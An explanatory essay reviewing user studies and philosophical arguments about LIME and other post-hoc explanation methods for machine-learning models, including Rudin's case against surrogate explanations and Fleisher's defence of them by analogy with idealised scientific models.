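A person who has been refused a loan usually can't run such tests and must rely on what the lender provides. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current explanation methods could satisfy it without further information, such as a guarantee that the model is simple or that the explanation holds throughout a stated region. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, had already argued on legal, philosophical and technical grounds that such methods are unsuitable when the provider and the recipient have conflicting interests. A model's owner can make explanations misleading, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study how many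 queries outsiders would need to check them. The results on informativeness apply even when the lender computes every explanation honestly.

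## What people learn from LIME explanations

The results on informativeness apply to a reader who draws every valid conclusion from an explanation and no invalid ones. The LIME paper's criterion is about real readers, such as doctors and developers, so we need experiments with people to find out what they gain. The earliest experiments tested whether people could use LIME to spot a cue that a model shouldn't rely on, and most people could. Later experiments tested whether people could predict the model's output on new inputs, which is harder, and there is much less evidence that LIME helps with this.

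### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

Before recruiting anyone, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated the task. They added ten artificial words to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other, so a model could gain accuracy by using it. In the test data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews in both classes, so it was useless for prediction there. They then trained pairs of random forests until the two forests in a pair had almost the same validation accuracy but differed by at least five percentage points on the test data. A simulated user looked at a few explanations, marked any artificial words in them as untrustworthy, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on the marked words. Over 800 runs, this user chose the better forest most often when shown LIME explanations selected by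 SP-LIME.

Real people have to recognise misleading words, which the simulated user knew in advance. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers knew a little about religion but were not experts in machine learning. They compared the original newsgroup classifier with the version trained without many of the misleading words. That version did worse on held-out posts but better on web pages. Each worker saw six posts, with up to six important words for each classifier, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. With LIME explanations selected by SP-LIME, 89% of the workers chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

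Some of this success isn't specific to LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues report that workers who saw explanations from the greedy word-removal procedure also did well, though not as well as those with LIME. Any method that shows a reader "Posting" and "Host" reveals the answer. No group saw the posts without explanations, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the explanations added. There is some indirect evidence from an earlier study by Groce and colleagues, which the LIME paper cites. People in that study looked at many mistakes on the same newsgroup data and didn't notice its serious problems.

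In the next experiment, crowd workers repaired the worse classifier. Ten workers each saw ten explained posts, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words that the classifier shouldn't use. Ribeiro and colleagues deleted each worker's words and trained ten new classifiers. Two more rounds, with five people working on each classifier, produced 50 and then 250 classifiers. A round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers didn't know that the web pages existed. The workers also largely agreed on which words to remove. When SP-LIME chose the posts, they removed an average of 200 words, 174 of which were each picked by at least half of the users. When the posts were random, they removed an average of 157 words and improved the classifier less.

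The workers judged words by their meaning. This works when a word unrelated to religion is a shortcut, but it would fail for a suppressor. If a model's explanation included age for a disease unrelated to age, someone would probably delete that feature, and the model could no longer use age to correct the blood pressure reading.

### Huskies and wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a bad image classifier, using 20 photographs in which all the wolves were in snow and none of the huskies were. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky.

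At this point, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. This time, only 3 trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow.

The rise from 12 to 25 is too large to be chance, even in such a small sample, but LIME's explanations may not account for all of it. Some students might have noticed the snow just by looking at the photographs again, and the experiment had no control group that did so without explanations. All the students saw a bad classifier, so the fall in trust was appropriate, but the experiment can't show whether explanations would also make people distrust a good one.

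In this example, a student who realised that snow means "wolf" could predict the model's output for nearly any photograph, though Ribeiro and colleagues didn't ask the students to try. But few models depend on a single cue. When a classifier uses "not" and "bad" in combination, a reader can know that both words matter and still predict the output wrongly.

### Anchors, a response to LIME from its own inventors

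Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed the rules in *Anchors* to cure what they call LIME's "unclear coverage", the reader's uncertainty about which other inputs an explanation applies to. Let A be a rule that the instance x satisfies, and let f be the black box. The rule's precision is

prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A),

where z is a random perturbation. Ribeiro and colleagues call A an anchor if its precision is at least 0.95. Its coverage is the probability that a random perturbation satisfies it. The algorithm finds an anchor as follows:

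1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Add each feature of the instance in turn as a condition, which makes a set of longer rules.
3. Query the black box on perturbations that satisfy these rules, drawing more where two rules are hard to separate, and keep the ten with the highest precision.
4. Extend these rules in the same way. Of the rules that reach a precision of 0.95 with high confidence, return the one with the greatest coverage.

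One example is a model that answers questions about a photograph of a dog. When asked what animal is in the picture, it answers "dog", and the anchor for this answer is the word "What". The model also answers "dog" when asked what floor is in the picture. A reader who sees this anchor can predict the model's answers to many questions, including absurd ones.

Ribeiro and colleagues first compared LIME and anchors with simulated users on three tabular datasets and three kinds of model. A naive user who applied each LIME explanation to every test case predicted the model's output correctly 66% to 81% of the time. A user who applied anchors only where their conditions held was right 93% to almost 100% of the time, but a single anchor covered only 1% to 29% of the cases. The LIME user could match this precision by answering only when the surrogate's probability was above a threshold. Neither method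 then consistently covered more cases than the other. But the threshold needed ranged from 67% to 91%, and a real user would have no way to find it.

They then tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Each student worked with two tabular datasets, using LIME for one and anchors for the other. One model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the other whether a released prisoner would be arrested again. The students saw ten predictions without explanations and tried to predict the model's output for ten new cases. They made predictions again after seeing one explanation, and again after two. They also predicted a model's answers to questions about two images. Ribeiro and colleagues told them to answer only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". The table gives the percentage of answers that were right and, in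 brackets, the percentage of cases the students answered.

| Explanations seen | Income | Re-arrest | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 (79.6) | 83.1 (63.5) | 61.5 (39.8) | 68.4 (30.8) |
| One from LIME | 68.3 (89.2) | 98.1 (55.4) | 57.5 (71.5) | 76.3 (54.2) |
| One anchor | 100.0 (43.1) | 97.8 (24.6) | 93.0 (31.9) | 98.9 (27.3) |
| Two from LIME | 89.9 (78.5) | 72.9 (63.1) | – | – |
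| Two anchors | 87.4 (62.3) | 95.8 (45.4) | – | – |

With anchors, the students were right about nearly everything they answered, and they usually knew when to abstain. With LIME, they answered more often, but their precision varied widely. For the first image, LIME nearly doubled the share of questions they felt able to answer, but their answers were slightly less accurate than with no explanation. The students also took longer with LIME. On the income data, after one explanation, they needed 28.5 seconds per prediction, compared with 13.0 with an anchor. Many said that applying a rule was easier than combining weights, and 21 of the 26 preferred anchors.

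LIME does better if one counts correct predictions among all cases, including those that the students skipped. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 61% for the income data after one LIME explanation, against 43% after one anchor and 44% with no explanation. LIME scores highest in all four tasks after one explanation, though guessing raises this score. On the first image, LIME users were confidently wrong about roughly 30% of all questions, twice the rate without explanations, while anchor users were wrong about 2%. Which method is better therefore depends on how harmful a wrong prediction is compared with an "I don't know", and for a doctor a confident error is likely to be worse.

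The figures are also noisy because there were so few students. Precision with LIME on the re-arrest data fell from 98.1% after one explanation to 72.9% after two, which is lower than with no explanation. The drop could be chance, or the students may have struggled to combine two sets of weights.

Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may be preferable to anchors for predictions close to a decision boundary. Their model gave one man a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000, and the anchor for this prediction was a rule with nine conditions, including his age range, race, occupation and country. The rule applies to almost nobody else, and readers learn little from it except that the case is close. LIME's weights at least suggest which features count for and against the prediction, though readers may still apply them to cases where they don't hold.

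### Predicting the model with and without LIME

The results of the Anchors study are hard to interpret for two reasons. The students could skip hard cases, and they might sometimes have predicted the model's output by working out the right answer themselves. If a model is usually right about who earns a high income, anyone who knows something about incomes can often predict its output without understanding how it works.

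Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, removed both problems. Participants had to answer every question, and the model was wrong in half the cases, so guessing the true category would score 50%. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They predicted the outputs of two neural networks, one that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000.

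In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted the model's output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the output for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the model's prediction for it and an edited version of the input, and predicted the model's output for the edited version. They did this first without explanations and then with an explanation of the original prediction. Half of the edits left the model's prediction unchanged.

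Besides LIME and anchors, Hase and Bansal tested a method that shows a similar case the model has learned (prototype), one that shows edits leading to a different prediction (decision boundary), and a combination of all four. Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did". The table combines the forward and counterfactual tests and gives gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

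| Method | Gain, census records | Gain, film reviews | Rating, census records | Rating, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 5.36 | 4.78 |
| Anchors | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 4.99 | 3.86 |
| Prototype | 1.7 ± 10.1 | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 4.20 | 4.45 |
| Decision boundary | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 4.61 | 3.85 |
| Combination | 0.3 ± 10.3 | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 5.10 | 4.47 |

Without explanations, participants were right about 71% of the time on the census records and 63% on the film reviews. LIME's gain on the census records is the only one in the table clearly above zero, and it is probably the best evidence that LIME helps people predict a model's behaviour. Practice could have contributed, since participants answered the same questions twice, but it would have helped with the other methods too, and their gains were much smaller.

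LIME's true gain could be anywhere from 2 to 20 points. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, grouping the results both by type of data and by type of test, and with a 5% threshold about one would look significant by luck. Two did, this one and the prototype method's result in the counterfactual test. It is also odd that the combination, which included LIME's explanations, hardly helped on the census records. Either the additional material made LIME's explanations less useful, or part of LIME's gain was luck.

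For the film reviews, LIME received the highest rating of the five methods but barely improved participants' predictions. Hase and Bansal found no sign that participants who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict correctly in the counterfactual test. They couldn't rule out a modest link, since on the film reviews a rating of 5 instead of 4 could be associated with anything from a 2.9-point fall in accuracy to a 5.2-point rise. Still, people who find an explanation clear may not have learned how the model behaves.

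Two sentences from the study show when LIME helps. The network classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. LIME gave positive weight to "funny" and "moment" and negative weight to "sucks". The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept both positive words, so a reader would expect the prediction to stay positive, and it did. Among users of LIME and the prototype method, correct answers for this item rose from three to five out of six.

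The network also classified the other sentence, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", as positive. The edited version changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", and the prediction became negative. LIME had listed all three original words, but each had a weight below 0.04, while the surrogate's starting value (its output before adding any weights) was 0.91. Nobody could have foreseen the change from these numbers. LIME's coefficients for text describe the effect of removing words, whereas this edit replaced them.

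### Misreading the chart

Some readers can't use a LIME explanation to predict anything because they can't tell what its chart shows. In *Why model why?*, Dieber and Kirrane (2020) showed six people LIME's standard output for a model that predicts whether it will rain the next day in Australia. Three had some knowledge of machine learning, and none had heard of explainable AI. The output consisted of the predicted probabilities, a bar chart of the coefficients, and a table of the day's measurements. All six had trouble with the bar chart, and only one could say why the model had made its prediction. Their average rating of how well they could interpret the output was 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 10.

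Dieber and Kirrane then explained each part and showed a second example, and the average rating rose to 7.66. Four of the six also noticed that the R² values were low and began to doubt the explanations. This suggests that even beginners can use a measure of fit if someone tells them what it means. But the rating only measures how well people thought they understood, and six people are too few to show much more than that these problems occur.

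Some of the numbers seemed inconsistent. In one example, afternoon humidity had a coefficient of 0.31 in favour of rain, although the model gave rain a probability of 0.21. Both numbers can be right because the surrogate adds its coefficients, some of which are negative, to a starting value. The three parts of the output didn't include this value, though Hase and Bansal did show it to their participants. Two interviewees concluded that the coefficients were probabilities because they lay between 0 and 1, and Dieber and Kirrane count this as correct. But a coefficient is a difference between average probabilities and can be negative, so even people who study LIME can misread its output.

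### Over-trust among data scientists

Experts can also be too quick to accept what an explanation seems to show. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how data scientists use two other tools, SHAP and a readable additive model of the kind Caruana and colleagues built. They left out LIME because it explains only single predictions. But SHAP, like LIME, gives each input a signed number, so LIME's users could easily make similar mistakes.

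Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model of people's incomes. The task contained six problems of the kind data scientists meet at work. For example, the researchers had replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, so the model's predictions jumped at 38. Only four participants noticed something was wrong. One saw the jump and couldn't explain it, but accepted it because "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

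Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 data scientists to test how closely people examine explanations. About half of them saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they found the explanations no less reasonable than the other participants did, and they were no less willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, about two thirds thought the model was ready for deployment. More experienced data scientists were less likely to accept the nonsensical charts.

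This complicates the 2016 results. The crowd workers who chose between classifiers knew that one had to be worse, and the header words were obviously out of place. The data scientists had no such prompt, and many made up reasons why odd patterns might be sensible. People may be good at spotting a bad cue when the task leads them to look for one, and much worse when they come across it in ordinary work. Kaur et al. (2024) cited several studies as evidence that practitioners and lay people misuse and over-trust interpretability tools.

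### User studies since 2025

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared six ways of displaying explanations of biased models. Participants' comprehension scores were highest with the LIME chart, at 41.2, just ahead of two SHAP charts at 39.7 and 38.7, and lowest with anchors, at 23.0. This is consistent with the 2018 study, in which students with anchors made few wrong predictions partly because they skipped so many cases. Understanding what a chart shows about a model is also different from predicting the model's output on new inputs.

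The CP profile, a curve that shows how the prediction changes as one input varies, came second-last, at 23.9. Such a curve would show a doctor that the predicted chance of recovery peaks at 50 mg, which LIME's list can't do. Participants also trusted the model most and saw the least bias in it when they were shown this display. So readers may learn less from a chart than from a short list of weights, even if the chart contains more information about the shape of a relationship.

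Across the study, people with higher comprehension scores tended to trust the model less, though the correlation was weak (−0.28). Lower trust was sensible because the models were biased, and it is consistent with the fall in trust among the students who saw the snow.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested the effect of having a large language model add a written explanation to charts from LIME and other methods. Participants felt that they understood the AI's decisions better, and they also trusted it more. Trust rose by about 0.7 points for every additional point of perceived understanding, and the written explanations had no clear effect on trust apart from this. However, participants rated their own understanding, and in Hase and Bansal's experiment such ratings didn't predict who could foresee the model's output. A fluent explanation could therefore make people trust a model without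 teaching them anything about it.

Other researchers are trying to correct misreadings directly. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) presents a conversational guide to address conclusions that an explanation doesn't support, such as treating a statement about one loan applicant as a rule for all. The guide was tested on 316 people, most of whom had only some knowledge of AI or less.

Many studies measure whether explanations help people make better decisions, and the results are mostly disappointing. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes an earlier meta-analysis of 44 studies from nine papers, which found that adding explanations to an AI's output did not significantly change people's performance. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes experiments in which explanations of single predictions helped no more than showing the model's confidence.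 It also cites a recent survey that found inconsistent results for trust, understanding and performance. These reviews cover many methods besides LIME. Better decisions are also a different goal from the LIME paper's criterion, because someone may understand how a model reached its prediction and still not know whether the prediction is right.

Research on trust has relied heavily on what people report. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, covers 90 studies selected from more than 1,300. Sixty measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the other 30 used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. Tests of prediction like Hase and Bansal's take more effort. Their estimate of LIME's benefit on census records, based on 179 responses, had a margin of error of almost nine points, and halving it would take about four times as many responses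 for each method.

Researchers can save money by using a language model in place of human readers, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such simulators can make predictions without using the explanation. A language model that can already guess from a film review how a classifier will label it may score well whether the explanation is good or bad. Hase and Bansal addressed the same problem in human studies by measuring how well people could predict the model's outputs before seeing any explanations.

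## Whether a simplified and partly false model can explain

A LIME surrogate has a few coefficients where the black box may have millions of parameters, calculates its output differently, and for some inputs gives a different output. Some critics conclude that it can't explain the black box at all, while defenders point out that scientists routinely explain things with simplified and partly false models.

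Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case against surrogates. It has four steps:

1. An explanation that agreed completely with the black box would equal the black box, and nobody would need the original.
2. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs.
3. Readers can't tell whether it is wrong for the case in front of them, so they can't trust the explanation or the black box.
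4. For high-stakes decisions, such as those about parole or medical treatment, people should therefore use models that are interpretable in themselves.

### Agreement with the black box

The first step holds for an explanation that imitates the whole black box. If six coefficients gave the same output as a random forest for every possible patient, a hospital could discard the forest. But LIME imitates the black box only around one instance, where a simple surrogate can be exactly right and still be unable to replace the black box. For example, many neural networks compute a score that is exactly linear in the inputs within a small region, and follow a different linear formula in the next region. An explanation can also be a true statement about the black box instead of a copy of it. In the "not bad" example, "deleting 'bad' lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.6" is true but leaves out almost everything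 about the model.

The second step holds for nearly all of LIME's surrogates, since a linear formula can't match a non-linear black box everywhere. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) cites proofs that, for most non-trivial models, finding explanations that are both interpretable and faithful is computationally intractable. These proofs concern the hardest cases, so a surrogate may still fit the black box well near a particular patient.

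Rudin supports the third step with the example of an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. A tenth of its explanations are then wrong, Rudin argues, so nobody can trust any of them. But the 90% measures how often the two models' outputs match, and a developer who can query both models can check whether they match on a given input and on others near it. Suppose she tests 300 new random perturbations of the input, and the models agree on every one. If they disagreed on 1% or more of such inputs, the chance of this result would be under 5%. She can therefore be fairly sure that disagreements are rare among inputs drawn this way, though she doesn't know where any remaining ones are. So the third step fails for a developer who runs these checks, but it holds for a loan applicant who can't query either model.

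### The right output for the wrong reason

Rudin thinks a more important problem is that a surrogate can match the black box's outputs while relying on different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can approximate one that uses only age and criminal history.

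Default LIME is less prone to this mistake. ProPublica worked from the scores of real defendants, whereas LIME changes each feature independently, so a column for race that the black box ignored would get a coefficient close to zero. LIME variants that use more realistic perturbations could bring the mistake back because they restore the correlations between features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the general problem as one of identifiability, in which incompatible explanations can fit equally well if the chosen queries don't distinguish between two surrogates. Someone who wants to know whether a model uses race may therefore have to query it about people with unrealistic combinations of features.

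Rudin suggests calling these approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. These names suit LIME, since its coefficient for a table is roughly the difference between two average responses. The coefficient is true as a statement about those averages, but becomes false when someone reads it as the effect of changing one input in this patient's record, or as a step in the model's calculation. The new name might prevent some of these misreadings. But the LIME paper requires only an understanding of how the inputs relate to the response, and a summary can sometimes provide that.

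### Whether a readable model would do as well

The fourth step follows from the other three only if there is also a readable model that is accurate enough. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables with meaningful columns. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet three rules based on age and number of past crimes predict re-arrest equally well. Using more factors also creates more chances for data-entry errors. If people enter 1% of the 130 answers wrongly, 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped more, because they led the team to correct the data.

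These examples don't settle the question for images or language, where many developers think that neural networks are much more accurate. Rudin believes that developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, and she had not encountered a high-stakes application that required a complete black box. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) allows black boxes in high-stakes decisions only when "absolutely necessary", and expresses doubt that they ever are.

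The legal scholars Babic and Cohen (2023) call algorithms that produce explanations after the fact "insincere-by-design" and say they are often of very little value to legislators. Price (2025) reviews their article in *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations* and agrees that people need to understand decisions where procedural justice or democratic freedom is at stake. American credit-reporting law takes this approach. But Price thinks people might accept less understanding of many medical systems in return for better performance.

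Rudin's recommendation can hold even if surrogates explain something. If a readable model predicts as well as the black box, the reader can inspect the model that makes the decision without worrying about a surrogate's fit. If no such model exists, a hospital can't choose between the black box and a less accurate readable model from the surrogate's errors alone. It would also need to know how many more patients the readable model would misdiagnose.

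### Fleisher's comparison with the ideal gas law

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that a surrogate computes a different function from the black box and matches it imperfectly, but rejects the inference that it therefore probably gives no significant understanding. Scientists often use *idealisations*, deliberate misrepresentations that make a model more useful. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to its amount n and temperature T, where R is a constant. It treats the molecules as though they did not attract one another, which is false of every real gas. A more accurate equation exists, but someone who learns the simple law still understands gases better than before.

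Fleisher's other example is a model of vampire bats, which feed companions whose hunt failed. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false, and both population size and reproduction affect how real bats evolve. Leaving out these complications makes it easier to see that a bat can benefit from feeding others because it gets fed in return.

According to Fleisher, LIME has three of the benefits of simplified, partly false models. Its surrogates are simple enough to follow. They show which inputs make no important difference by leaving them out or, in images, greying them out. They also capture patterns that people care about, such as how a small change in income would affect a loan application, and omit the rest of the network's behaviour.

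The first benefit is real but proves little, as Fleisher concedes, because it is easy to invent a simple and obviously false model. The second is less secure. Physicists can ignore the forces between molecules at low pressure because they can calculate the corrections and see that these are tiny. LIME's list, by contrast, does not show why an input was left out. The input may hardly matter, the list may already have K entries, or opposite effects may have cancelled out, as they did for "bad" at one kernel width.

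The third benefit applies more to C-LIME than to LIME as most people use it. Fleisher describes a method that examines small changes to the input, which default LIME doesn't do. In the loan example, default LIME gave some applicants a coefficient of zero for income, although a small rise in income would have improved their scores.

These problems don't refute Fleisher's conclusion, which is only that no objection in principle rules out understanding through surrogates. Fleisher grants that successful uses may be rare at present. Surrogates, like other scientific models, have to earn trust by fitting the observations and making useful predictions.

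*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) borrows a stricter standard from constructive empiricism, a philosophy of science in which a theory must fit all the available observations but need not describe anything unobservable. A surrogate would have to reproduce every response recorded from the black box so far, which would exclude most simplified models. No linear surrogate can do this even for the four versions of "not bad". But the same standard would reject the ideal gas law as soon as someone measured a gas at high pressure, so it is too strict to decide whether an idealisation can be useful.

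### Approximations and everyday explanations

In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) also compare surrogates with scientific models, but draw a more pessimistic conclusion. Engineers can rely on Newton's physics because they know roughly where it breaks down. Someone who receives a surrogate likewise needs to know where it is accurate, where it fails, and where nobody has checked. Without that knowledge, the surrogate is incomprehensible at best and misleading at worst. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore see surrogates as a "do it yourself kit" that experts can use to answer what-if questions, and they doubt that surrogates are much use to the people affected by a decision.

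They use the example of identifying a creature by its legs and wings to show that a single fixed weight for each feature can't describe some judgements. Suppose someone believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. Learning that it has three wings won't change this belief, since it has probably lost one, but learning that it has two might suggest a fly. The person would call it a spider only if it had both eight legs and no wings.

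According to research on everyday explanations, people ask why one thing happened instead of another and expect to hear one or two causes out of many. The person explaining adapts the answer to the listener in conversation. LIME also selects a few causes, but it compares the instance with an average over thousands of altered copies instead of with the alternative the person has in mind, and it can't answer follow-up questions.

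Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer contrastive explanations, which name a specific change that would have altered the output. For the patient on 30 mg in the drug-dose model, one would be "the model would have predicted 85% instead of 82% if the dose had been 34.2 mg". A single query can confirm this, without a surrogate that might fit badly. But the doctor still doesn't know what happens at 90 mg, and someone has to choose which change to report. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove that these explanations, which computer scientists call counterfactual, can also be uninformative unless the reader knows something more, such as how steeply the model's predictions can change.

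Fleisher thinks Mittelstadt and colleagues underestimate how much people can learn from idealised models. But Fleisher also notes that people who use the gas law understand its limits well. The two sides therefore disagree less about experts than about whether a doctor or a loan applicant would understand a simplified model's limits similarly well.

### Sullivan's test

*SIDEs* (Sullivan 2024) offers a way to separate legitimate idealisations from deceptive explanations. Falsehood alone doesn't make an explanation deceptive. The ideal gas law is false, but what it distorts barely affects the answer. A Dutch health institute's model of nitrogen pollution, however, distorted the comparison between roads and farms that people wanted to make. To save computing time, it assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This overstated farms' share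 of the pollution, and the institute later dropped the assumption.

Sullivan's framework asks whether an explanation has a suitable purpose, whether its method of simplifying suits that purpose, whether it passes a test of what it may distort, and whether users understand its limits. For methods like LIME, Sullivan tries out the standard of *minimalist idealisation*, which permits distortion only of things that make no difference to the result. Let b be the black box and e the explanation model. Two possible tests are:

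- Map: e(x) = b(x) for every input x.
- Elimination: b(X − Y) = b(X), where X is the full set of inputs and Y is any set of inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant.

One can weaken either test by requiring it to hold only with a probability above some threshold. Sullivan thinks this may suit debugging, but not someone who wants to know the actual reason for a decision.

LIME fails the map test because its overall agreement with the black box is too low. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method agreed with the black box about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. This is unsurprising, since LIME isn't designed to match the black box everywhere. The elimination test is fairer to LIME because it applies to one decision at a time. LIME passes it for the model that checks a review for either "food" or both "about" and "everything", because deleting all the words with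 coefficients near zero leaves the output at 1.

But LIME can also fail, as it does for the model that outputs x₁ + x₂ when x₆ is negative and x₃ + x₄ when x₆ is positive. LIME gives x₆ a coefficient of zero, which marks it as irrelevant. Yet for an instance with x₁ = x₂ = 1, x₃ = x₄ = 4 and x₆ = −1, changing x₆ to 1 raises the output from 2 to 8.

A dishonest developer can exploit the same weakness. Sullivan cites an attack by Slack and colleagues that kept LIME and SHAP from identifying the most important feature. The attack works because perturbed records often differ from real ones, so a model can detect them and apply a harmless rule to them while still discriminating against real people.

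One clear purpose of LIME's distortions is to keep the list short and readable, which is enough for a developer looking for misleading words. But Ribeiro and colleagues describe the overall aim as trust, an aim Sullivan considers ambiguous. A patient may trust a diagnosis without understanding it, while other users trust a decision only once they understand the reasons. Advising a loan applicant is a different purpose, because the advice depends on how income, debt and repayment are related in the world.

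Researchers know LIME's general limits, but they usually need further queries to learn the limits of a particular explanation. The reader typically knows even less, because the chart leaves out the settings. A caption could supply some of this, for example "average difference in the model's score when this word is present, across copies of the text with about half the words deleted". By Sullivan's standard, LIME is therefore defensible as a developer's tool for finding suspicious inputs, but not as a list given to a patient or loan applicant without explanation. LIME's distortions often affect the signs and rankings that patients and applicants rely on, much as the nitrogen model distorted the comparison between roads and farms.

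### Agreement between methods

Sullivan suggests using several imperfect models together, as chemists do with two incompatible theories of chemical bonds. An auditor could compare LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. But someone would have to decide how to combine conflicting results, and lay readers might find several explanations overwhelming.

Schuster and Boge (2025) argue in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that, because the correct explanation is usually unknown, each method must give similar explanations for similar cases and different ones for different cases. Methods with the same goal must then agree with one another. Schuster and Boge report that LIME and SHAP often disagree, and conclude that there are currently insufficient grounds to trust them.

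Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence that they are correct when they share the same flaw. LIME and Kernel SHAP can both give a negative coefficient to a feature with a positive slope, so a reader who takes the coefficient's sign for the slope's will be misled by both. Two methods may also disagree because they correctly answer different questions. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, and that researchers still have to find out how closely the two are related. Many questions about a model's behaviour can be tested more directly by changing the input and querying the black box.

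### From the model to the world

Scientists often want to use a model to learn about a disease or the climate, not just about the model itself. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly accurate model and a perfectly faithful explanation aren't enough for this. Accuracy means that the model's predictions match the outcomes, and faithfulness means that the explanation matches the model. Neither shows that the model reaches its predictions the way nature produces the outcomes.

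The suppressor example supports them, because in it even a perfect copy of a perfect model gives weight to an input that has no connection with the outcome. Haufe and colleagues stress that a scientist would be wrong to look for a cause in that input.

Oh and Jin allow that explanations can suggest hypotheses, as long as other theory or evidence supports them. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, likewise hold that the output of explanation methods can be valuable in scientific research, but only if researchers make it testable. These points limit Fleisher's comparison, because the gas law describes gases, whereas a LIME surrogate describes only a trained model. They do not count against LIME's own criterion.

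### Evidence that would move each side

Rudin's recommendation depends most on how accurate readable models are. If a readable model detected as many tumours in scans as the best neural network, Fleisher would agree that there was strong reason to use it. If it missed many more, the case for a black box with an imperfect explanation would be much stronger, and Rudin's experience with tabular data would be of little help in choosing between them.

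Fleisher's defence depends on whether LIME usually distorts only what doesn't matter. Researchers could test this on models in use by changing the inputs that LIME leaves out and counting how often the decision stays the same. Sullivan knew of no experiment that captured the elimination test, though Han and colleagues came close when they altered the features that LIME ranked lowest in predictions of life expectancy. If the decision usually stayed the same under realistic changes, that would support the comparison with the gas law, while frequent changes in the decision would suggest that LIME's omissions are mostly errors.

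The remaining disagreement is about what readers can do with an explanation. For Fleisher, understanding includes being able to use the information in an explanation, so experiments on whether people can predict a model's output are relevant. One group could see LIME's usual list, a second the same list with the range where it applies and its measured fit, and a third a readable model of equal accuracy. All three would then predict outputs inside and outside that range, and could answer "I don't know". If the second group predicted well inside the range and mostly answered "I don't know" outside it, people would be using LIME's surrogates much as engineers use Newton's physics. If they applied the list everywhere, Mittelstadt and colleagues would be right to doubt that lay readers can handle approximations. If the third group did best, Rudin's advice would hold for that task, even if LIME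 had taught the others something.
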